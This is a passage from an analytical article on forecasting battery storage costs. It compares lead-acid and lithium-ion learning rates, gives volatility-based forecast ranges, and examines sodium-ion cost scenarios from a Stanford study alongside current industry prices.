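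Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies using only earlier data, then comparing the results with actual costs. On average, the random walk was more accurate than the fitted trend line, especially a few years ahead. They also allowed for shocks that tend to continue from one year into the next, which widens the forecast ranges further.

K has to be estimated from past prices. In Lafond and colleagues' data, it is 0.023 for milk and 0.047 for wind turbines. Lithium-ion pack prices are more volatile, and their last three yearly changes (−20%, −8% and +5%) give a K of about 0.14. Three changes are too few for a good estimate, so the table also shows ranges for half that value. The table starts from $117 in 2026 and uses a decline of 13.1% a year, estimated from 24 yearly changes.

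| Year | Central forecast | 95% range, K = 0.07 | 95% range, K = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $102 | $88–117 | $77–135 |
| 2031 | $58 | $41–81 | $30–114 |
| 2036 | $29 | $17–48 | $10–81 |

With the larger K, the 2031 range runs from a quarter of today's price to roughly today's price. A planner given only the central figure of $58 would not know how wide the range is.

The model also doesn't account for material costs. The central forecast for 2036 is well below $42, the lowest of Schmidt's raw-material cost floors for lithium-ion, so the lower half of the 2036 range deserves less confidence than the formula implies.

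The formula makes the result of the test from 2016 look less decisive. With K, the volatility, at 0.14, the range around the 13.1% forecast for 2025 is $39 to $271, which easily includes the outcome of $108. If the 3% rate came from 55 yearly changes and had the same K, its range would be $114 to $674. The outcome is just below that range, so this single nine-year test only narrowly rules out the slow rate. If K were half as large, the lower limit would be $178, and the test would clearly rule out the slow rate.

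Lafond and colleagues put Wright's law in the same form by replacing the yearly drift with that year's growth in cumulative production, multiplied by the slope of the experience curve. In their tests, the errors of the two methods were highly correlated, even though Wright's law uses more information and should in principle give better forecasts. When one forecast was too low, the other usually was too, so a forecaster who switches models still needs to give a range.

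### Current projections

Cole and colleagues collected projections from utilities, consultancies and public agencies, all published since 2023. They left out those that merely repeated the laboratory's own earlier numbers, expressed the rest relative to 2024, and took the lowest, median and highest values for 2026, 2035 and 2050. For a four-hour US system, in 2024 dollars per kilowatt-hour, this gave:

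| Case | 2024 | 2035 | 2050 | Annual decline, 2024–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $334 | $147 | $108 | 7.2% |
| Middle | $334 | $243 | $178 | 2.9% |
| High | $334 | $339 | $307 | −0.1% |

In the middle case, costs fall at almost exactly the old lead-acid rate. Even in the low case, the 2035 cost is about twice the $71 that a steady 13.1% decline would give. The laboratory's 2.9% is the median of what other forecasters expected for whole installations, and wasn't derived from lead-acid prices. Most of those forecasters expected costs to fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

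The range of the three cases reflects disagreement among forecasters, not probability. The high case is the most pessimistic publication in the collection, and nobody knows how likely it is. Farmer and Lafond warn that experts can share a bias, as when, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

The laboratory's newer Annual Technology Baseline, which Frank (2026) announced in September 2026 in *Electricity Annual Technology Baseline 2025 Update Now Available*, forecasts no faster a fall in costs than Cole does, but its percentages are larger because they start from an earlier year. NLR's *Utility-Scale Battery Storage* gives cost reductions of 22%, 45% and 66% between 2023 and 2035, and the laboratory assumes that costs in 2023 were 30% higher than in 2024. Raising Cole's 2024 figure by 30% makes his three cases match these reductions almost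 exactly.

BloombergNEF's outlook for levelized cost is similarly cautious. The company's benchmark for a four-hour project fell by 27% in 2025, to $78 per megawatt-hour, and should reach $58 by 2035, a decline of 2.9% a year, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power*. BloombergNEF also expects average pack prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery supply chain research, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up* that prices had peaked in early 2026 and were already coming down.

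### What could change the trend?

Lithium's price swings currently matter more than those of any other material. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), a Chinese business news report, quotes an executive at the storage supplier Envision who says the price of lithium carbonate fell from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. He expects this alone to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. That is more than a year of cost reduction at the long-run rate, but a return to the earlier lithium price would reverse it just as quickly.

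Taxes and tariffs mostly shift the price once. China cut its export tax rebate on batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will abolish it in January 2027. If the loss of the remaining 6% passes entirely to foreign buyers, it will cancel about five months of price decline at 13.1% a year, or almost two years at 3%. North American packs, at $145, cost 65% more than Chinese ones, which puts American buyers about three and a half years behind at 13.1% a year. Prices there can still fall at the old rate from this higher level, unless governments keep raising trade barriers.

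Overcapacity is harder to allow for, because it makes past progress look better than it was. BloombergNEF attributed the low prices of 2025 partly to Chinese manufacturers producing more cells than their home market needed and undercutting each other. The IEA also described suppliers selling at a loss. Some of the 45% drop in stationary prices that year therefore did not reflect lower costs. *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026) reported that Chinese makers were raising their prices for storage cells by September 2026. If $108 was an unsustainably low price, the 13.1% forecast for 2025 was too low by more than the 5% in the test.

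For grid storage, the costs outside the battery may slow the decline in total cost for longer than any other factor. Cole and colleagues break down the $334 system cost for 2024 into $210 for battery cabinets and $124 for everything else, including inverters, electrical equipment, labour and taxes. By 2035, they expect the cabinets to fall to $128 but everything else to stay about the same, at $126, which would then be about half of the system's cost.

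Suppose the cabinets did better than Cole expects and kept getting 13.1% cheaper each year, while the other costs stayed at $124:

| Year | Cabinets | Everything else | Whole system | Fall over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $210 | $124 | $334 | 8.2% |
| 2035 | $45 | $124 | $169 | 3.5% |
| 2050 | $5 | $124 | $129 | 0.6% |

By 2035 the system's cost is falling only slightly faster than the lead-acid rate, although its batteries are improving as fast as before.

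In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) find that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while average costs for the rest of a wind project have not fallen in almost three decades of data. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar power is a more encouraging precedent, since modules and the rest of the installation have both become about 12% cheaper a year.

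Storage costs could follow the path of either solar or wind. According to Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025), the global average price of a complete storage system fell by 31% in 2025, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, which looks more like solar. But suppliers' prices exclude some of the costs of building a project, and the American figures look more like wind.

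Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. They expect solar power to cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under an exponential trend, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower growth taken from decarbonization scenarios by Way and colleagues. They consider this difference small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast so far ahead. Growth in battery production will also have to slow once most new cars are electric and grids have the storage they need.

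## What would a fair comparison of storage costs require?

The 3% rate for lead-acid and the 13% rate for lithium-ion cover different years, levels of assembly and growth rates, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much faster lithium-ion improves. A comparison that isolated the effect of battery type would have to meet eight requirements, and published data meet few of them for both batteries.

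| Requirement | Lead-acid data | Lithium-ion data | Met for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level of assembly | Mostly modules | Cells, packs and installed systems | Only in short series and one-year surveys |
| Same inflation adjustment | GDP deflator for 1950–2005 | A different US price index | No, but easy to correct |
| Production measured in energy | Estimates from tonnes of lead | Records in watt-hours | No |
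| Same stage of life | Prices start almost 70 years after factory production did | Prices start at launch | No |
| Enough doublings of production | At most three and a half | More than 13 | No |
| Material prices separated | 1989–2012, with a constant amount of lead per battery | A breakdown for two periods | Partly |
| Same service | Recent estimates of cycle life | Recent estimates of cycle life | For recent years only |
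| Stated errors | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they measure only the fit of the line |

An analyst can compare today's prices at the same level of assembly. PNNL defines a "storage block" as the most basic working unit, which for lithium-ion means the battery modules, their rack and the management electronics. This block is comparable to an electric car's pack. A "storage system" adds the container, cables and cooling. *2018 Energy Storage Pricing Survey* (Baxter, 2019) used similar levels for 14 technologies, including lead-acid, and drew on 70 interviews and 197 price quotes. Such surveys give a fair comparison for one year, but measuring how fast prices change requires repeating the same survey for decades.

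Counting production in tonnes of lead is a bigger problem, because it misses the extra storage that manufacturers learned to get from each tonne. When they cut the lead used per kilowatt-hour from 20 kilograms to 17.5, each tonne provided 14% more storage. The inflation adjustment matters less, because anyone with the original prices can apply one index to both batteries.

### Lining up the two batteries by stage of life

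Comparing the batteries in the same calendar years puts an old industry beside a new one. Comparing them by the number of years since launch is little better, because one industry may produce more in a year than the other did in thirty. A better measure of age is the number of times cumulative production has doubled:

age = log₂(X ÷ X₀)

X is cumulative production in kilowatt-hours and X₀ is a starting amount. The analyst plots price against age and compares the two batteries' slopes over the same range. If X₀ is the same for both batteries, say one gigawatt-hour, the chart compares the industries when they have made equal amounts of storage. If X₀ is each battery's own first-year output, the chart compares them after equal numbers of doublings since launch. The two methods would give different results if one industry began with much larger factories.

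The published experience curves don't overlap in cumulative capacity, so they offer no common starting amount for a comparison. Schmidt's curve for lead-acid modules runs from about 1,000 gigawatt-hours to about 11,000. His lithium-ion curves end in the 2010s, before lithium-ion had reached 1,000. In *Sodium-ion battery cost projections and their impact on the global energy system*, Keiner, Jasper and colleagues put the cumulative capacity of vehicle batteries at about 200 gigawatt-hours in 2020 and 2,200 in 2025. Lithium-ion therefore entered the range of the lead-acid curve only in the early 2020s.

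The older lead-acid record, from 1950 to 2005, overlaps more but has no production figures. If cumulative lead-acid production was 1,000 gigawatt-hours in 1989 and had grown by 5% to 10% a year since 1950, it was roughly between 24 and 150 gigawatt-hours in 1950. Lithium-ion output was 20 gigawatt-hours in 2010, according to Kittner and colleagues, and growth rates before and after that year imply that cumulative production passed through the same range between about 2008 and 2013. By this estimate, a lead-acid battery from 1950 is comparable to a lithium-ion battery from around 2010, rather than one from 1991.

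Lithium-ion packs still became 16% cheaper each year after 2010, so the alignment alone doesn't remove the gap in annual rates. But it may remove the gap per doubling. The table converts lead-acid's 3% annual decline into a learning rate for several assumed growth rates:

| Assumed yearly growth of cumulative lead-acid production | Doublings, 1950–2005 | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 35% |
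| 7% | 5.4 | 27% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 20% |
| 15% | 11.1 | 14% |

At 10% growth, lead-acid prices fell about 20% per doubling, the usual figure for lithium-ion cells, and at slower growth they fell more. This estimate is very uncertain, because the error range of the annual rate alone puts it anywhere from 12% to 27%. A high figure also would not prove that manufacturers learned quickly, because cheaper lead could have caused part of the decline. Still, the 3% annual rate is not a good reason to think that lead-acid prices fell less per doubling than lithium-ion prices did.

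The later lead-acid data suggest a much slower decline. Schmidt's learning rate of 4%, with cumulative production growing by about 11% a year, means prices fell by about 0.6% a year. If prices fell that slowly from 1989 to 2005, they must have fallen by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1989 to average 3% over the whole period. This would be a marked slowdown as the technology aged, although the two series follow different products and the price of lead may explain some of the change.

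Researchers disagree about whether to expect such a slowdown. In the literature that Kittner and colleagues review, some argue that costs fall fastest during early research, and others that they fall fastest once companies compete for customers. A third argument is that the parts that improve slowly come to make up most of the cost, as they do in grid systems. Lithium-ion's cost decline showed no clear slowing up to 2016, but measured by production, the technology was then at an earlier stage than lead-acid was in 1989.

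### What is missing before 1945?

Koh and Magee's data on energy per kilogram go back to 1884, but their cost data start only after 1945. Their data therefore show how the performance of early batteries improved, but not how the price changed.

Most of the doublings in the battery's cumulative production probably happened before the price record starts in 1950. Suppose, as a guess, that the industry had made one megawatt-hour of storage after its first year and 100 gigawatt-hours by 1950. Cumulative production would then have doubled between 16 and 17 times before the record starts, compared with about seven times between 1950 and 2012.

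With so many doublings, even one reliable price from the 1880s would help in estimating the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, the first batteries would have cost about 41 times as much as those of 1950, after adjusting for inflation. At 10%, they would have cost about six times as much. Even with a 50% error in the early price, these two rates would be easy to tell apart.

Old catalogues or company accounts may contain such prices, but the analyst would also need the battery's capacity and the speed of discharge at which the maker measured it, because a lead-acid battery delivers much less energy in two hours than in fifty. The price might not include the acid, the containers or the installation, and large buyers may have paid less than the listed amount. Official US national accounts begin in 1929, so any adjustment for earlier inflation relies on historians' reconstructions.

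World production of lead-acid batteries probably cannot be reconstructed. Estimating it from lead statistics would require separating the lead used in batteries from that used in pipes, paint and other products, and the amount of lead per kilowatt-hour changed over time by an unknown amount. A historian might therefore establish roughly how much cheaper the batteries became between 1885 and 1945, but could estimate the decline per doubling of production only within wide limits.

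### The batteries that nobody studies

A forecaster who discards lead-acid as too old may make the opposite error by treating lithium-ion as a typical new battery. Researchers have 25 price series for lithium-ion cells because the battery succeeded. Technologies that stall sell few units, attract few analysts and leave short price records, so a forecaster who looks for well-documented new batteries will mostly find successful ones.

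Sodium-sulphur batteries, which store energy in molten sodium and sulphur at nearly 300°C, are an example. Grid operators have used them for years, but Kittner and colleagues could find no feasible learning rate in the prices they collected and plotted them without a fitted line. They left out other storage technologies because the data were insufficient. By their account, compressed air storage has only two commercial plants, which is too few for an experience curve. In Baxter's survey, flywheels that can run for four hours cost at least $676 per kilowatt-hour, while lithium-ion systems of the same duration started at $420.

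A technology can drop out of the record for reasons other than a high price. Baxter found that six-hour sodium battery systems cost between $379 and $440 per kilowatt-hour in 2018, about the same as large lithium-ion systems at $407. That year's prices alone would have made both technologies look competitive, although only lithium-ion's price had been falling steeply.

Including the less successful technologies lowers the average learning rate. In the updated chart by Kittner and colleagues, the four lithium-ion curves average 20.5%. The average across all seven technologies with a measured rate is 12% if each technology counts once, however many curves it has. Adding sodium-sulphur with a rate of zero lowers the average to 10.5%. Zero is a guess, because nobody could measure the rate, and it may have been positive or negative.

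Selection also affects the number of doublings, and this probably matters more. Suppose ten new batteries all have a learning rate of 20%. Cumulative production grows by 50% a year for one of them and by 5% a year for the other nine, which find few buyers. The successful battery gets 12.2% cheaper each year and the others 1.6%, for an average of 2.7%. That average is close to the old lead-acid rate, though none of the ten batteries gets cheaper at that rate.

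### A forecast for sodium-ion that avoids a single rate

Sodium-ion batteries are a good test of which rate to borrow because they are new and closely related to lithium-ion batteries. They work the same way but move sodium ions between the electrodes, and factories can make them with much the same equipment. Sodium is cheap and abundant, but its ions are larger and heavier, so the batteries need more material per kilowatt-hour. Graphite also stores sodium poorly, so manufacturers use a disordered material called hard carbon instead.

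Yao, Benson and Chueh (2024), in *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*, a study from Stanford University, forecast each part of the cell's price separately. In simplified form, their model is:

cell price = Σ [kilograms per kilowatt-hour × (mineral cost + processing cost)] + manufacturing cost

The sum includes the electrode materials, electrolyte, separator, metal foils and other parts. Mineral costs follow market prices and set a minimum cost. Processing and manufacturing costs fall with cumulative production, each at its own learning rate. The kilograms of material needed per kilowatt-hour fall as engineers improve the cell, then level off at a physical or practical limit.

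An example with invented numbers and a single material illustrates the mechanism. A $90 cell needs 6 kilograms of material per kilowatt-hour, at $3 a kilogram for minerals and $7 for processing, plus $30 of manufacturing. Over ten years, production of the material doubles five times and its processing has a learning rate of 15%, so processing falls to $3.11. Engineers reduce the material needed to 5 kilograms. Manufacturing has a learning rate of 20% but only three doublings, because the factories draw on experience that the lithium-ion industry already has. The new price is:

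5 × ($3 + $3.11) + $30 × 0.8³ ≈ $46

A single learning rate of 20% over five doublings would have given $29. If minerals doubled in price, the component forecast would rise to $61, while the single-rate forecast would stay the same.

For lithium-ion, Yao and colleagues found that every component had a lower learning rate than the whole cell, whose learning rate averaged about 21% in earlier studies. The difference came from better cell designs that needed less material. Learning rates were relatively high for complicated processes, such as making cathode material and assembling cells, and low for simple ones, such as making foil.

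They then transferred these rates to sodium-ion. They took the manufacturing rate from one consultancy's cost breakdown of nickel-based lithium-ion cells and applied it to both LFP and sodium-ion cells. They also credited sodium-ion factories with all the production experience of lithium-ion. This makes sodium-ion's starting cost low, but manufacturing costs then follow the same curve for both batteries, so any advantage for sodium-ion has to come from materials.

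### Six thousand scenarios

The study combined seven uncertain factors in every possible way, which gave 6,048 scenarios:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Improvements in cell design up to 2030 | 28 |
| Sodium-ion's share of the battery market | 3 |
| Lithium price, from about $10,500 to $50,900 a tonne | 3 |
| Nickel price | 3 |
| A shock to the graphite supply in 2027, or none | 2 |
| Whether production experience starts afresh for the anode alone or for both electrodes | 2 |
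| Learning rates as for lithium-ion, or higher | 2 |

For each scenario, Yao and colleagues calculated the probability that sodium-ion would be cheaper than LFP in a given year. They call it "price parity" once that probability reaches 20% and "price advantage" once it exceeds 80%. Their threshold for parity is low, because at 20% sodium-ion is still much more likely to be the more expensive battery.

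More than 40% of the scenarios reached parity by 2030, but 2,522 scenarios, or 42%, produced no price advantage before 2050. If lithium rose to about $50,000 a tonne and stayed there, over 55% of the design paths led to an advantage before 2035. If it stayed near $10,000, virtually none did unless graphite also became scarce. In one scenario, the graphite shortage brought the advantage forward from 2047 to 2038.

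These percentages are shares of the design paths studied, not probabilities. The study counted every path equally, including risky ones that eliminate the anode material, so adding ten more optimistic designs would have raised the share of successes without making success more likely.

Most of the assumptions favour sodium-ion. The researchers assume that new factories reach high yields immediately and that lithium-ion gets none of the next-generation materials its makers are developing. Two of the three researchers have a stake in lithium-ion. Yao co-founded a battery manufacturer, and Chueh co-founded a company that develops LFP cathode material. But their doubts about sodium-ion deserve some weight, because they found it unlikely to have an advantage before 2030 even under favourable assumptions.

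The published version appeared in Nature Energy in 2025 as *Critically assessing sodium-ion technology roadmaps and scenarios for techno-economic competitiveness*. Commentators read it in opposite ways. ESS News' *Sodium-ion batteries face uphill struggle to beat lithium-ion on cost* (2025) stressed how hard it would be to undercut cheap lithium-ion cells in the near term, while Nykvist (2025), in *On par with lithium-ion*, wrote that sodium-ion could soon be competitive under a range of scenarios. Both readings are fair because the study's results depend so much on the price of lithium.

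### Does the transfer from lithium-ion hold up?

The argument for the transfer is that similar processes should have similar learning rates. Yao and colleagues support this with the pattern they saw among lithium-ion components, but they had only about a dozen fitted rates and no formal measure of complexity. They also extrapolated the rates over a longer period than the original data covered.

The price of hard carbon allows a rough check. According to Battery-Tech's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Reach Cost Parity with Lithium by 2026*, it was 60,000 to 70,000 yuan a tonne in 2024 and was projected to fall by about 42%, to 35,000 to 40,000 yuan, in 2026. Battery-Tech's *How Sodium-Ion Technology Is Disrupting the Global Battery Market in 2026* reports that sodium-ion shipments reached 9 gigawatt-hours in 2025, up 150% in a year. If cumulative production grew at that pace for two years, it would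 double 2.6 times, and the projected fall in the price of hard carbon would be 19% per doubling.

This is close to the 20% in the study's more aggressive setting and probably above the rate for graphite, which in the study falls between the rates for foils and cathodes. The transferred rate may therefore be too low for the anode. But the 2026 price is a projection from a trade site, and two years of prices in a young market may reflect falling margins as much as falling costs.

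The forecasts changed only modestly when Yao and colleagues raised the borrowed learning rates for the cathode, anode and electrolyte to 20%. Sodium-ion's market share had very little effect. Cell voltage, the charge each electrode can hold and the nickel content mattered much more, so the weakest part of the forecasts is the list of future designs, for which no historical rate exists.

Cell design has improved faster than in most of the study's paths. The study's standard cell stored 134 watt-hours per kilogram in 2024, and a path with improvements to both electrodes reached 174 by 2030. CATL's sodium-ion cells for cars already store 175, according to Dialogue Earth's *Chinese company signs world's largest sodium-ion battery storage deal*.

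Lithium-ion prices also fell faster than projected. The study projected that LFP cells would cost $51 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, in 2023 dollars. Battery-Tech reports $55 to $60 for large purchases in 2026, or roughly $51 to $55 in 2023 dollars. LFP cells are therefore close to their projected 2030 price four years early, although suppliers selling at a loss may have contributed.

The price of lithium covered much of the study's range within a short time. *Soaring lithium prices and China's mass production* (Huang, 2026) reports that it more than tripled in China in the year to July 2026. An Envision executive described a later fall from 210,000 yuan a tonne (about $31,000) to 80,000 yuan (about $12,000). The first price is close to the study's baseline, and the second is close to its low case, in which sodium-ion almost never wins.

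### What sodium-ion costs now

According to Dialogue Earth, an executive at the sodium-ion maker HiNa told Chinese media that sodium-ion cells cost 0.5 to 0.7 yuan per watt-hour and LFP cells cost 0.3 to 0.5 yuan. In dollars, that is $74 to $100 per kilowatt-hour for sodium-ion and about $44 to $74 for LFP. At the midpoints of the yuan ranges, sodium-ion cells cost 50% more.

Other figures make the gap look much smaller. Horn (2026), in a social media post that links to a pv magazine article, gives an upfront cost of $229 per kilowatt-hour for sodium-ion and $200 for LFP, a difference of 15%. The post doesn't state the level of assembly, but $200 is far too high for LFP cells alone. In both comparisons, sodium-ion costs about $29 more per kilowatt-hour, which is half the price of LFP cells but only a seventh of the price of a larger assembly.

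A fair comparison also has to account for the service a battery provides. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie sees sodium-ion approaching LFP on cell cost and estimates that it could cost 21% less to own over 20 years, despite its higher purchase price, according to ESS News' *Sodium-ion batteries*. Sodium-ion therefore costs more per kilowatt-hour of capacity but may already be cheaper on a measure closer to levelized cost.

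Battery-Tech mentions a much lower forecast of about $19 per kilowatt-hour for CATL's sodium-ion cells. In the Stanford model, manufacturing one sodium-ion design costs about $32 before materials, so a price of $19 would require a much cheaper factory or a seller willing to lose money. Energy Central's *Sodium-ion battery cell cost could drop to $40/kWh, says IRENA* reports the International Renewable Energy Agency's figure of $40, which is easier to reconcile with the model.

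Published dates for when sodium-ion will match LFP are just as scattered. *Sodium batteries to cut below LFP costs in 2027* (Huang, 2026) draws on analysis by two investment firms. According to a May 2026 ESS News headline, complete storage systems won't reach parity before 2031. In pv magazine's *Sodium-ion batteries now competitive in niche markets* (2026), the researcher Hossain expects parity in cost and performance in the mid-2030s. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the forecasts concern different levels of assembly and different services.

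Companies that give up will be missing from later records of these prices. S&P Global (2025) reports that Bedrock Materials, an American start-up, abandoned sodium-ion after its own modelling showed that the battery couldn't compete while lithium stayed abundant. Its chief executive said that independent researchers at Stanford had reached the same conclusion. But the Stanford group had consulted him as an industry expert, so the two conclusions are less independent than he implied.

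### Which rate should a forecaster borrow?

Many forecasters will still want one number. The table applies several candidates to a $90 cell, near the middle of the sodium-ion range, over ten years in which cumulative production doubles five times:

| Borrowed rate | Source of the rate | Price after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Lead-acid, 1950–2005 | $66 |
| 13.1% a year | Lithium-ion cells, 1992–2016 | $22 |
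| 4% per doubling | Lead-acid modules | $73 |
| 12% per doubling | Seven storage technologies, counted once each | $47 |
| 20% per doubling | Lithium-ion cells | $29 |

The earlier component example gave $46, almost the same as the mixed class, but only because of the numbers chosen for it. The mixed rate uses no information about sodium-ion. It averages pumped hydro, which is custom-built at each site, with mass-produced cells. Kittner and colleagues note that custom-built products tend to have lower learning rates than mass-produced ones, which is a reason to leave hydro out of the class for any battery.

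Lead-acid is a poor basis for estimating how fast sodium-ion costs will fall. It shares neither sodium-ion's materials nor most of its manufacturing process, and the decades with good data came late in lead-acid's history. Lithium-ion is the natural source for estimating manufacturing costs. Its overall rate of cost decline is less suitable because it includes the effects of a shift away from expensive cobalt and a doubling of energy density that sodium-ion may not repeat.

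Keiner and colleagues' study shows how a single borrowed learning rate, even a sensible one, can mislead. They applied rates of 12%, 15% and 20% from the lithium-ion literature to both batteries. They also started both at almost the same system cost, about €116 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and tied both costs to the growth of the whole battery market. The two batteries therefore cost nearly the same for 25 years if their rates are equal, and otherwise the one given the higher rate becomes cheaper.

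Their eight main scenarios never give lithium-ion the higher rate, on the grounds that sodium-ion would then have no business case. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to study how a successful sodium-ion battery would affect the energy system. Using these scenarios to forecast whether sodium-ion will succeed would repeat the selection error, because they already exclude the cases in which it loses.

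A forecaster can reduce the error by using two comparison groups. Closely related technologies should supply the cost decline per doubling, estimated for each component where the data allow, with current mineral prices as a floor. The number of doublings should be based on the wider class of storage technologies that reached the market, including those that stalled. For sodium-ion batteries, the decline per doubling falls within a fairly narrow range. The number of doublings is much harder to estimate, since supply agreements for more than 70 gigawatt-hours could lead to several doublings within a few years or, if lithium stays cheap, go partly unfilled.
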